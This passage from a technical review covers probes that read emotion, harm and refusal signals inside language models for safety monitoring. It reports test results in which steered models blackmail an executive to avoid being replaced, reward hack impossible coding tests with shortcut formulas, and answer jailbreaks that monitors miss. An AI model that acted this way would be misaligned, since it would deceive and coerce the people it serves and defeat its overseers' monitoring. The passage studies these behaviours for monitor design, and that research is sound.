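However, other-speaker vectors seem to combine what the other party feels with how the current speaker will react. The vector for an angry other speaker is closest to the current-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). When the researchers steered the model after the neutral greeting "Hi, Claude.", the vector for a frightened other speaker made it offer reassurance, and the one for an angry other speaker made it apologise. This combination could partly come from the dialogues, if the model wrote the more natural pairs of emotions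 more convincingly.

### Four comparisons across the layers

To see how the readings change with depth, Sofroniew and colleagues compared prompts that were identical except for a word or a digit. In one pair, a user says that ten years into their marriage things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words. In early layers, the "happy" readings differed most at the changed word and very little over the party description. In late layers, they still differed over that description, most at "throwing", and they differed markedly at the last template token.

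Another user feels great after taking 1000 mg or 8000 mg of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, and asks for help getting more. The larger dose can be fatal. In late layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose during the user's message, and above all at the last template token. Early layers showed no clear difference at the digit, but by then the model has read only "I just took 8", so no layer could register an overdose. The later words give a fairer comparison. The high reading at those words can't be the user's emotion, because the user is happy. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as an assessment of the situation, which makes it perceived content that the user never expressed.

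The third comparison contrasted users who say they are feeling an emotion with users who say they are not. At the emotion word, early layers gave similar positive readings for both, but in late layers the reading for the negated statement fell almost to zero. At the word "now", which ends the statement, the readings differed even in early layers. At the last template token, which can get this information only through attention, they differed only in later layers.

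The fourth test used sixteen prompts in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people again. When a word such as "her" referred to a calm friend, the "calm" reading was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low.

### "Sensory" and "action" layers

Sofroniew and colleagues describe a progression across layers, based on results like these. The earliest layers represent the emotional associations of individual words. Early-middle layers, which they call "sensory", represent the emotion of the current phrase in its context. Middle-late layers, which they call "action", represent the emotion that matters for predicting the next words. They call the sensory and action stages local because the readings follow the current or coming phrase rather than a lasting mood of the assistant.

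A language model predicts the next token at every position in a conversation. Within the user's message, it predicts the user's next words, and it predicts its own output only from the last template token onwards. A monitor that reads an "action" layer throughout the conversation will therefore sometimes read predictions of what the user will say.

The four comparisons are good evidence for the first step, from words to their meaning in context, but much weaker evidence that later layers then shift to the planned reply. A struggling marriage is sad and calls for a gentler answer, and an overdose is frightening and calls for a worried one. In both cases the perceived content and the upcoming behaviour have the same label, so the late differences at the last template token could reflect either. In the calm friend comparison, the later layers retrieve a fact about someone who is neither the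 user nor the assistant, so they still carry perceived content at a depth where they supposedly represent action.

The eight mismatched prompts separate the two labels, but the correlations of 0.11, 0.59 and 0.87 don't compare layers. A direct test of the progression would read every layer at the last template token on a few hundred such prompts, to find where the readings stop matching the user and start matching the reply.

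Sofroniew and colleagues came closer to this by giving the same prompts to Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When a user called it basically perfect, the earlier version gave a flattered reply, whereas the final version replied that such praise made it uncomfortable, and the final version's "happy" and "excited" readings were lower. Across the prompts, the difference between the two versions at the last template token grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent the planned reply. But small changes from training also tend to accumulate from layer to layer, so the difference might grow with depth even if no layer represented a plan.

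### The search for a lasting emotional state

If the model represented the assistant's emotion at every token, a monitor could read it at any of them. To look for such a representation, Sofroniew and colleagues generated scripts that first describe a speaker's emotion. The speaker then expresses it, hides it, talks about a neutral topic, tells a story with a different emotion in it, or discusses someone else's feelings. They trained a logistic regression probe to identify, from the speaker's words, which of fifteen emotions the script had described.

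On held-out scripts, the probe was right 71% of the time when the speaker expressed the emotion, 76% when the speaker hid it and 39% on neutral topics, compared with 7% for guessing. Surprisingly, it was most accurate, at 83%, when the speaker was discussing somebody else's emotion. On ordinary documents its readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotion in them. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the scripts.

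The paper concludes that a lasting emotional state, if one exists, is either nonlinear or stored implicitly in what attention can retrieve from earlier tokens. In the second case, the model could look up the emotion when needed without copying it to every position. A monitor that samples one arbitrary token could miss the state.

The scripts about hidden emotions did produce one useful set of vectors, which Sofroniew and colleagues call emotion deflection vectors. They respond when a situation implies an emotion that the speaker does not express, such as when someone who might well be angry says "I am not angry". Steering with one of these vectors made a grieving character say he was fine. During a politely worded blackmail email, the anger-deflection reading rose while the ordinary anger reading stayed low, so a monitor with only the ordinary vector would have shown little. Steering with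 the deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often the model blackmailed.

### Steering the model's preferences

To find out whether the model uses the story vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues first studied its choices between 64 activities, from fact-checking to helping someone commit fraud. They asked about all 4,032 ordered pairs and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The model tended to prefer activities whose tokens had higher "blissful" readings (r = 0.71) and to avoid those with higher "hostile" readings (r = −0.74).

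They then split the activities in half and steered the middle layers only on the tokens that described one half. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was chosen over another 50% of the time would be chosen 77% of the time after the first change and 15% after the second. Across 35 emotions, the vectors whose readings better predicted preference also tended to have larger steering effects (r = 0.85).

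In an appendix, the researchers repeat the "blissful" and "hostile" experiments at different layers. Readings predicted preference about equally well at all of these layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle range, so correlation alone would have given no reason to prefer that range. The researchers suggest that attention heads in the middle layers read the emotion from the activity's tokens. This would also explain why later steering does little, since a change at those tokens matters only if a later attention step still reads them. The useful layers could well differ for steering at the last template token.

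The steering also changed how the model represented the activities. Under moderate steering toward "blissful", the model described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At a strength of 0.5, where the added vector is half as long as a typical residual-stream vector, its description no longer mentioned fraud. The preference experiment used that strength. Some of the shift in Elo may therefore occur because the model no longer represents what the activity is, and the rest seems to come at least partly from changes in how it represents the activity's content.

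### Blackmail and reward hacking

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles a company's email. It learns that a new system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognised the test so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone. Without steering, the earlier version chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering it towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and steering it away from "calm" raised it to 66%. Steering it away from "desperate" or towards "calm" lowered the rate to zero.

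Other emotions had less regular effects. Anger raised the blackmail rate up to a point and then lowered it, because a very angry model told the whole company about the affair and so gave up its leverage. Telling the company still harms Kyle, so a lower blackmail rate doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether the mood is positive or negative.

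In the second experiment, the model was given programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. It could admit this or reward hack, which means passing the tests without doing what they are meant to check. In one task, it had to add up long lists faster than the programming language allows. The numbers in every test list were evenly spaced, so the model could pass with a shortcut formula that gives wrong sums for other lists. Across seven tasks, the rate of reward hacking was about 5% with a strong push away from "desperate" and about 70% with an equally strong push towards it. For "calm", the rate was about 65% with a push away and 10% with a push towards it.

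In runs with less calm, the model's text showed clear signs of emotion, with outbursts in capital letters. In runs with extra desperation, the model cheated more but its text showed no clear signs of emotion, so someone who monitored only the transcript could have missed the influence of the "desperate" vector.

All this is good evidence that the vectors influence behaviour, but it doesn't show that a high "desperate" reading predicts blackmail. In one transcript, the reading rose sharply when the model read Kyle's desperate plea to a colleague to keep the affair private, which expressed Kyle's own emotion. It was also high later, while the model was reasoning towards blackmail. A simple threshold could raise an alarm at both points.

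Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the prompt fifty times each and found higher "desperate" readings before the reply on the versions that led to more blackmail. The reading at the last template token is identical in all fifty runs of a version, so it can't distinguish the runs that end in blackmail from those that don't. It can only rank the six versions, and the more desperate-sounding emails may simply provoke more blackmail. To predict individual runs, a monitor would have to read tokens the model has already written.

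### Whether the depths transfer to other models

Two replications give reasons for caution about using the two-thirds depth in a different model, though they measured only how emotion vectors built from stories were arranged at each layer, which is simpler than measuring the emotion of a coming reply. In Sonnet 4.5, the main axis of variation among the 171 vectors runs from negative to positive emotions, which psychologists call valence. At the usual layer, an emotion's place on this axis correlates with human ratings of how pleasant it is (r = 0.81).

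van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, looked for the same axis in two small models with openly available weights. They used two sets of stories, one written by each model. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the original procedure much more closely, with 205,200 new stories by Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell's subject was the base version of Gemma-2-27B, which has had no training as an assistant.

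| Model | Layers | Where the main axis follows valence | Correlation at two-thirds depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | undisclosed | correlation given for one layer | 0.81 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42 | strongest at layers 13–16 (31–38%), collapses at 17 (40%) | 0.02–0.10 |
| Apertus-8B | 32 | near zero up to layer 17 (53%), strong from 20–22 (63–69%) | 0.57–0.69 |
| Gemma-2-27B, base | 46 | moderate from the start, rises at layers 22–26 (48–57%), then level | 0.72 |

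The ranges cover the two sets of stories. Two-thirds depth would be reasonable in Apertus-8B and Gemma-2-27B, but in Gemma-4-E4B it is far past the collapse, where the main axis is almost unrelated to valence.

The correlation can collapse without Gemma-4-E4B losing the information, because it uses only the largest axis of variation. If some other difference between the stories becomes larger, valence can move to a smaller axis and the correlation will drop. This is probably what happened. van der Ben and colleagues found that the overall arrangement of the emotion vectors stayed similar across all the layers of Gemma-4-E4B, with a score of at least 0.73 between any two layers (1 means identical). A probe trained directly on valence might work well at layer 28, but it would need to be trained at that layer, because the direction that best matched valence changed from layer to layer in both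 models.

The method may also account for some of the difference between models. van der Ben and colleagues used nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the original study, and averaged over whole stories without leaving out the first 50 tokens. In Apertus-8B, the correlation stays almost constant from layer 2 to layer 11, at 0.02 on one set of stories and 0.09 on the other. Something large and unrelated to emotion seems to dominate the main axis in those layers and hide any valence information they contain.

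Hollowell checked how much of the pattern exists before the first layer. Averaging the fixed input vectors of the stories' tokens gave a valence correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. Much of this geometry therefore comes from the choice of words. Arousal, the difference between intense and subdued emotions, depends much more on the network's computation. Its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.18 in the input vectors to 0.67 at layer 31.

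These measurements describe how a model arranges the emotions in stories it reads, and none of them involves a reply. They can therefore test whether a depth carries over from one model to another, but not whether "sensory" layers give way to "action" layers. Hollowell states that the token-by-token findings have not been replicated in Gemma and leaves steering out of scope. Van der Ben and colleagues name steering as future work.

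Hollowell also found a problem for monitors that use the highest reading over all tokens. On ordinary text, 53% of the emotion vectors had their highest reading on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". The surrounding passages were usually emotional, so the peak was usually in the right region but on a poor token within it. In top-scoring documents that contained the emotion's name, the peak fell on that word only 9 times in 148. Averaging the readings over a passage should be safer than using the highest one.

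Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, to tell apart ten emotions in people's descriptions of situations. Accuracy peaked at 64% at layer 11 (39% depth), compared with 55% for a classifier that only counted words. Probe accuracy stayed close to its peak from layer 8 to layer 17 (29–61% depth) and then declined, so two-thirds depth is slightly too late for reading perceived emotion in this model.

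Bollepally and colleagues then used directions from layer 11 to measure how strongly the user's emotion appeared in 200 messages and in the model's replies. The average similarity fell from 0.24 in the messages to 0.13 in the replies. It fell most for furious users, while replies to grateful users matched the emotion more strongly than the messages did. A divergence set needs this kind of gap between the user's emotion and the reply's. But the researchers obtained the reply figures by running the finished text back through the model, so we can't tell from these figures at which layer, or how early, the tone of the reply could have been predicted.

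## Harmful requests and the decision to refuse

A refusal is easier to identify than the tone of a reply. Models also answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, so both kinds of mismatch needed for a divergence set occur naturally. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such cases to argue that a model represents the harmfulness of a request at the last instruction token and its decision to refuse at the last template token.

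### From one refusal direction to two positions

Their starting point was a direction that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. It is the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions, taken at template tokens after the instruction. To erase such a direction r, scaled to length 1, one subtracts the part of each residual-stream vector that lies along it:

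h′ = h − (r · h) r

In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing r stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But harm and refusal nearly always occurred together in these prompts, so r could represent either or both. Later work also qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven sets of refusals and found that the directions differed, although steering with any of them had much the same effect.

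Zhao and colleagues noticed that chat models refused harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the instruction were missing. This suggested that the decision to refuse forms at those tokens. In Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, they found the centre of the vectors for harmful requests that the model refused and the centre for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which centre was closer to the harmful requests that the model answered and the harmless requests that it refused.

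At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to harmful requests it refused. At the last template token, they were closer to harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused were likewise closer to the other harmless requests at the last instruction token, and to the other refused requests at the last template token. Of the positions the researchers tried near the end of the prompt, only the last instruction token grouped both the answered harmful requests and the refused harmless ones by harmfulness in every model.

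Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have misclassified the mismatched requests. If it answered a harmful request because it had classified the request as harmless, its vector at the last template token would be among those of harmless requests even if that position represented only harmfulness.

The labels at the instruction token have a separate problem. According to Mishra and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues decided which requests counted as "accepted" there from a run without the closing template. Mishra and colleagues repeated that run on 18 models and found that removing the template mostly made replies incoherent. In Llama-3-8B, it raised the number of "accepted" harmful requests from 39 to 226, but the share with real compliance fell from 88% to 10%. If the original labels had the same flaw, many of the "accepted" requests weren't mismatches, and their position among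 the harmful ones means little.

### A steering test with opposite predictions

Zhao and colleagues also had causal evidence. They took a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the last template token. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Steering with either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the two by refusals alone.

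They therefore changed the task so that seeing harm and refusing would lead to different words. The prompt reported what a user wanted, asked whether this could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues give a cake and a bomb as examples:

| The user wants to make | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
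| a cake | No | Certainly (added) | No |
| a bomb | Certainly | No (subtracted) | No |

The bomb request tells us more than the cake request about how the refusal direction works. If adding that direction made requests look more harmful, the model would have kept saying "Certainly". It switched to "No", so the direction must work in some other way. The cake result is weaker evidence because "No" is both the correct answer and a typical way to begin a refusal, so a push towards refusal words would favour it even if the model's judgment of the cake had changed.

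This also leaves open how far the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse. A model that says "No" to a question about harm has answered the question, not declined to help. Zhao and colleagues describe the direction as a shallow refusal signal, and the test fits that description. The direction may mostly make the model more likely to produce words that often begin refusals.

### Latent Guard

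If a model still registers harm when it fails to refuse, a monitor could use that. Zhao and colleagues built one called Latent Guard, which reads the last instruction token. For each layer ℓ, let μ⁺_ℓ be the average vector of a set of harmful requests and μ⁻_ℓ that of a set of harmless ones. In Mishra and colleagues' notation, the score of a request x is

score(x) = 1/(L+1) · Σ_ℓ [ cos(h_ℓ, μ⁺_ℓ) − cos(h_ℓ, μ⁻_ℓ) ]

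where the sum runs from the input vectors (ℓ = 0) to the last layer, L. The monitor flags the request if the score is zero or more. Because it averages over all layers, nobody has to choose one.

The main test used jailbreaks, prompts worded to get a model to comply with something it would otherwise refuse. Some of them lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. On Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text. The harm signal also changed little when they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful instructions. *HARC* (2026) builds on this separation with a training method that links the harm and refusal directions, so that a jailbreak can't easily suppress one without the other.

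### A statistic for judgment and plan

Mishra and colleagues tested these claims on 15 open models from four developers, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They applied 19 scoring methods at each of the two positions, which gave 38 readers. The methods included Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural-network probes and four directions built to detect refusal.

In the mixture a·J + b·P described earlier, J is the judgment of the request and P is the plan to refuse it. Mishra and colleagues call a monitor faithful if its score depends mostly on J. A score that depends mostly on P can still catch more harm than the model's refusals do, because it is continuous and also picks up requests the model nearly refused.

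To measure how much of the plan a score contains, they compared pairs of models. Take models A and B, and keep only the requests that one refused and the other answered. Let x be a random request that only A refused and y a random one that only B refused. Ignoring ties, the AUROC of each model's score for that model's own refusals is

π_AB = P( s_A(x) > s_A(y) )

π_BA = P( s_B(y) > s_B(x) )

Now suppose that both scores depend only on the request, in the same way, so that s_A and s_B are the same function s. For every pair of requests, either s(x) > s(y) or s(y) > s(x), so the two probabilities add up to 1. The disagreement statistic

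Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

is then zero. For example, A might refuse blunt requests and B oddly worded ones, while both scores respond only to bluntness. A's score could then pick out A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7. B's score would rank the same requests in the same order and get 0.3 for B's refusals, and 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.

If each score follows its own model's decisions, both AUROCs can be above 0.5. For example, AUROCs of 0.8 and 0.65 give Π = 0.45 and an average of 0.725, since the average is always (1 + Π)/2. If one model refuses more than the other, this tends to raise one AUROC and lower the other, and the two effects cancel in the sum.

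A score of pure noise also gives Π = 0, so a low value is informative only if the score detects harm. For a high reference point, Mishra and colleagues measured the decision directly, using the model's probability of starting its reply with a typical refusal word such as "Sorry". This probability had a Π of 0.45 on their main set of 1,048 prompts. That is well below 1, partly because the refusal labels come from the full reply and contain errors.

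On the same prompts, Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. Its AUROC for harm at the instruction token was 0.80, so the low Π there isn't due to noise.

A regression gave a similar result. Mishra and colleagues controlled for whether a request was harmful and how many of the other models refused it. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score then multiplied the odds of refusal by only 1.15 at the instruction token, but by about 5 at the template token. Without the control for other models' refusals, the instruction-token factor was 2.4, because the models tend to represent the same requests as harmful.

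### Where the decision appears

They then computed Latent Guard's score separately at each layer, keeping the position and the prompts fixed to isolate the effect of depth. On a second set of reworded prompts, scores at the last template token from layers below about 40% depth were as independent of the model's decision as scores at the instruction token. Their dependence on the decision began to rise at 40–50% depth and in the last layers nearly matched that of the direct decision readout. On the main set, Π was at most 0.01 below 30% depth and reached 0.23–0.26 above 70%.

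A developer who wants to predict a refusal needs to read both a later layer and the later position, the template token. On the reworded prompts, a variant of Latent Guard that left out the first quarter of the layers had a Π of 0.12 at the instruction token and 0.39 at the template token. The four directions built specifically to detect refusal had a Π of 0.13–0.15 at the instruction token and 0.44–0.48 at the template token. These results are consistent with the emotion readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also resembled the coming reply at the later position.

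The layer curves are medians over models, grouped by relative depth, so in a particular model the change may be sharper or happen at a different depth. They also come from one simple method, and a more sensitive probe might detect the decision in an earlier layer.

The score became a better harm detector than the model's own refusals at the same depth where it began to follow the model's decision about whether to refuse. No layer at either position gave a score that was both independent of that decision and better than the refusals at detecting harm.

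### Detection at the same number of false alarms

Almost any monitor can catch more harmful requests if it flags more requests overall. Mishra and colleagues therefore treated the model's refusals as a detector and compared the monitors to it at the same false-alarm rate. If a model refused 24 harmless prompts, they set the monitor's threshold so that it also flagged 24 harmless prompts, then counted the harmful prompts it caught.

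For this they used 2,248 prompts whose wording suggested the wrong class. The 1,712 harmful prompts used slang or misspellings, gave a persuasive justification, or wrapped the request in a jailbreak. Of the 536 harmless prompts, 300 were wrapped in similar jailbreaks and 236 were ordinary instructions with one or two words replaced by violent or criminal-sounding ones. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

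| Detector | What it reads | AUROC for harm | Harmful prompts caught | Π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | the reply | – | 32.1% | – |
| Latent Guard | last instruction token | 0.62 | 22.5% | 0.05 |
| Linear probe | last instruction token | 0.81 | 31.5% | 0.09 |
| Neural-network probe | last instruction token | 0.81 | 36.0% | 0.09 |
| Latent Guard | last template token | 0.78 | 43.9% | 0.42 |
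| Word-frequency classifier | text only | 0.75 | 23.9% | 0 |
| Neural network on sentence embeddings | text only | 0.81 | 34.9% | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | text only | 0.81 | 39.5% | 0 |

The detection figures are medians over the 15 models. Π is a median over 78 pairs of models, because Mishra and colleagues left out two models whose refusal labels were mostly wrong on the prompts in dispute. Latent Guard used 200 training prompts, as in the original method, while the two probes and the first two text-only classifiers used 4,000. A sentence embedding is a vector summarising a text, produced by a separate small model.

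Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful prompts at the instruction token, where Zhao and colleagues placed it, and did clearly worse than refusal in 13 models. Moving it to the template token raised the catch rate to 44%. The gap between 44% and 32% overstates the benefit because both numbers are medians. The median gain within a single model was 7.4 percentage points. The gain was clear in 12 models, and the monitor did not do clearly worse in any.

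The comparison with text-only classifiers gives little sign of a richer judgment of harm inside the model. Latent Guard at the instruction token ranked harm less accurately than a word-frequency classifier in every model. The probes did better, but they barely outperformed classifiers trained on sentence embeddings of the same prompts. They were clearly better only on persuasive prompts, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of an equally simple classifier on sentence embeddings.

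It is possible to judge harm by much more than a prompt's wording. A commercial classifier called Jev, which compares each prompt with a written definition of harm, caught 66.8%. However, Jev requires a separate call to an outside service for every prompt, so it lacks the main advantage of a probe.

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether the template-token readers worked because they detected the plan. They trained linear probes at those tokens on increasing numbers of prompts labelled for harm. The gain over refusal fell from 8.2 points with 100 examples per class to −2.5 points with 2,000, and Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12, whereas more labels should have helped if the probes were detecting harm. The extra labels moved the probe away from the refusal signal that had made it useful. Choosing the last template token therefore doesn't guarantee a probe for upcoming behaviour, because the training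 labels matter as well.

### What counted as an answer

Any gain over refusal has to come from harmful prompts that count as answered. At the medians, Latent Guard at the template token flagged 18% of these and missed 6% of the prompts that the model refused. With a refusal rate of 32%, the net effect is roughly

0.68 × 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.06 ≈ 0.10

But a reply counted as an answer if it contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. Mishra and colleagues had a language model check 135 replies to harmful prompts that the rule counted as answers, and it found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals that used other wording. For example, when asked for statistics showing that blondes are less intelligent, Qwen3-8B replied that no credible evidence supports the claim, and the rule counted this as an answer. Much of the monitor's advantage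 is therefore in predicting whether a reply will contain a listed phrase rather than whether the model will actually give harmful help.

Some of the gain is real, since three or four of the twelve flagged "answers" whose openings the researchers read were full compliance, including a fake news bulletin about an earthquake in Tokyo. Twelve replies are too few to estimate a rate. All three monitors (Latent Guard at each of two positions, and Llama Guard 3) also missed a case in which Gemma-3-12B explained how people fabricate invoices after the user presented the request as fraud prevention. Each of the three models the researchers examined this way answered between 366 and 568 of the 750 persuasive prompts without any monitor flagging them.

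### Harmless prompts that sound alarming

Probes that were largely independent of the decision did much better than refusal in one case, when Mishra and colleagues set the thresholds on the alarming but harmless prompts alone. At both positions, probes trained on 2,000 examples per class then caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did. The neural network on sentence embeddings gained only 3.4 points with the same training prompts, so the activations held something useful that the embeddings lacked.

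With that threshold, however, the linear probe at the instruction token flagged 59% of the harmless prompts in jailbreak wrappings, while the models refused 4% of them. One of these prompts was a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science inside a fictitious system upgrade. The training set also contained many harmless prompts that sound alarming, which probably contributed to the gain. Such a probe could still help a developer whose users often write about killing processes or attacking an argument, if jailbreak-style wrappings are rare in harmless traffic.

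The instruction token and the template token gave different results on a harmless prompt asking for four synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in the opening paragraph of an essay. Llama-3-8B answered the prompt, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the instruction token, a false alarm triggered by the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B mistakenly refused the prompt, and Latent Guard made the same mistake by flagging it, but only at the template token.

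### How much of the separation holds up

Mishra and colleagues confirmed the distinction between the two positions on many more models, using a test that doesn't rely on labels from truncated prompts. They also showed at what depth the decision appears. They didn't repeat the steering test, so the steering evidence still comes from the three original models.

It is less clear what the template token contains before the model refuses. Each model might form its own estimate of how harmful a request is and refuse accordingly. Scores that track this estimate would differ between models and give a positive Π, as would scores that track a plan to refuse. Mishra and colleagues' statistic can't distinguish these two explanations, and the steering test with the cake and the bomb remains the best evidence that refusal is more than a second judgment of harm. The difference matters little for a monitor,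 since either signal would be weak when the model wrongly complies.

The internal judgment of harm is not generally more reliable than the refusal. There is some evidence that it is more reliable on persuasive prompts, where the median model refused only 4.7% and the best instruction-token reader caught up to 26%. But on slang, misspellings and other surface changes, refusal caught 65% and most instruction-token readers caught less. The pooled result therefore depends partly on the mix of attacks.

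The choice of threshold probably explains much of Latent Guard's original success. Mishra and colleagues could produce similar figures by setting thresholds on ordinary harmless prompts. A linear probe then flagged 72% of persuasive harmful prompts and 79% of jailbreaks that the model had answered, but also 35% of the reworded harmless prompts. Persuasive wording barely changed how well Llama Guard 3 ranked prompts by harmfulness, but at its own threshold it flagged only 11% of the persuasive prompts whose plain versions it had caught. The original difference between 75% and 17.8% may therefore reflect where the two thresholds were set more than what each monitor could detect.

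These results cover simple probes that read one token position. Such probes could have missed a judgment of harm spread over the whole request. Mishra and colleagues did not test probes that combine many positions, which did best in McKenzie and colleagues' work on high-stakes conversations. Each threshold was also based on only about 24 false alarms. Better refusal labels would set a higher standard for the monitors to meet.

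### Probes that respond to topic and wording

A probe that is independent of the model's decision can still fail to detect harm if it responds to the subject or phrasing of a request. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced the harmful parts of prompts with harmless ones, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Their probes, which mainly read the last token at the last layer, had been at least 98% accurate on the original prompts. Accuracy fell to 8–37% on the altered prompts because the probes classified most of them as malicious. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless prompts from two of the datasets, accuracy recovered to 83–100%. The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of the harmful datasets.

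In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) instead compared harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic. The main test had 70 such pairs, for example a request to deploy malware and one to analyse it after an attack. Schwarz trained difference-of-means probes for five models on broad collections of harmful and harmless prompts, where they reached AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. On the pairs, their AUROCs were only 0.701 to 0.860. At their original thresholds, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

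Schwarz had chosen the layer with the best AUROC on the broad collections. The chosen layers ranged from 34% to 75% depth, and none of the five probes transferred well to the pairs. Probes trained on the pairs did far better, reaching AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs at 41% to 54% depth in three models. The activations therefore contained the information, but the original probes had learned a different cue from the broad training data. Text-only classifiers trained on the pairs also reached 0.91 to 0.96, and adding activations did not measurably improve them.

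Rewording a harmful request can also change whether a model refuses it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect versions. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt ones and 340 of the indirect ones in at least one of eight attempts. Two automated graders judged most of the newly obtained answers harmful, so the softer wording hadn't simply made the requests milder.

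At the last instruction token, the model's harm reading fell as the wording softened. Among indirect requests, it averaged about 3.1 standard deviations above normal traffic for those the model refused and at most 1.5 for those it answered. A version of Latent Guard set to flag 1% of harmless conversations caught 66% of the refused indirect requests but only 24% of the answered ones. These results are compatible with Mishra and colleagues' finding that readings at this position are mostly independent of the decision, because blunt wording can raise both the harm reading and the chance of refusal in every model. The reading can then predict refusals without containing the decision.

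Karne also tested the effect of wording by steering Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier. Adding the average difference between its activations on blunt and indirect versions of requests made it flag 100% of the answered indirect requests, up from 26%, without changing the text. A shift computed only from harmless requests worked nearly as well, so the classifier was treating bluntness as a sign of harm. Training it on all three versions of each request, along with harmless requests written at the same three levels, raised its detection rate on answered requests from 24% to 89%.

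### Moving a harm probe to a newer model

Developers replace models often, and a probe would take less work to maintain if it kept working on each new model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harm probes on four base models and applied them unchanged, at the same layer, to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat version, and the other was a distilled version trained on answers written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The training prompts were deliberately difficult, with alarming words in both the harmful and the harmless prompts, as in questions about killing a person and killing a Python process.

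The probes' AUROCs were between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. In a simple model where the safe and unsafe prompts form two round, equally spread clouds, a rotation by an angle θ would leave the probe with cos θ of the separation between the classes, or 87% for 30°. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than expected from their angles. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score.

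These probes mostly detect perceived content. Tsatsos labelled prompts by whether a model should refuse them, did not measure refusals, and trained the probes on base models, which had not yet learned to act as assistants. It is unclear from this whether a probe for the decision to refuse would still work after the same changes, since chat training directly changes whether a model refuses.

On a second set of prompts, probes at one fixed layer per model family (56–85% depth) again ranked requests about as well on the successors as on the base models. But they responded partly to how harmful a prompt sounded. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, and 38% to 68% when Tsatsos applied them to the distilled models. So even when a probe's layer and weights can stay the same, its threshold needs to be reset for each new model.

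## True facts and instructed lies

Factual statements give cleaner labels than the prompts in the refusal experiments, because it is easier to settle whether Tokyo is in Japan than whether a request is harmful. Suppose a prompt shows a model the sentence "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and tells it to assess the sentence incorrectly. A model that complies will answer "False", so the content it has read differs from what it is about to say. A list of cities and countries can produce thousands of such cases.

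### Answers under honest and dishonest instructions

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, ran this experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. One instruction described an assistant that must always be truthful, another described one that must always be deceptive, and a neutral one mentioned neither honesty nor deception. The model could reply only "True" or "False". They trained a probe at every layer, at the last position before the reply, to predict the answer the instruction called for. They used logistic regression and TTPD, a method that looks for a truth direction that holds for both plain and negated sentences. The accuracies below are for TTPD.

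| Model and layer | Depth | Truthful instruction | Lying instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 25% | 53% | 52% |
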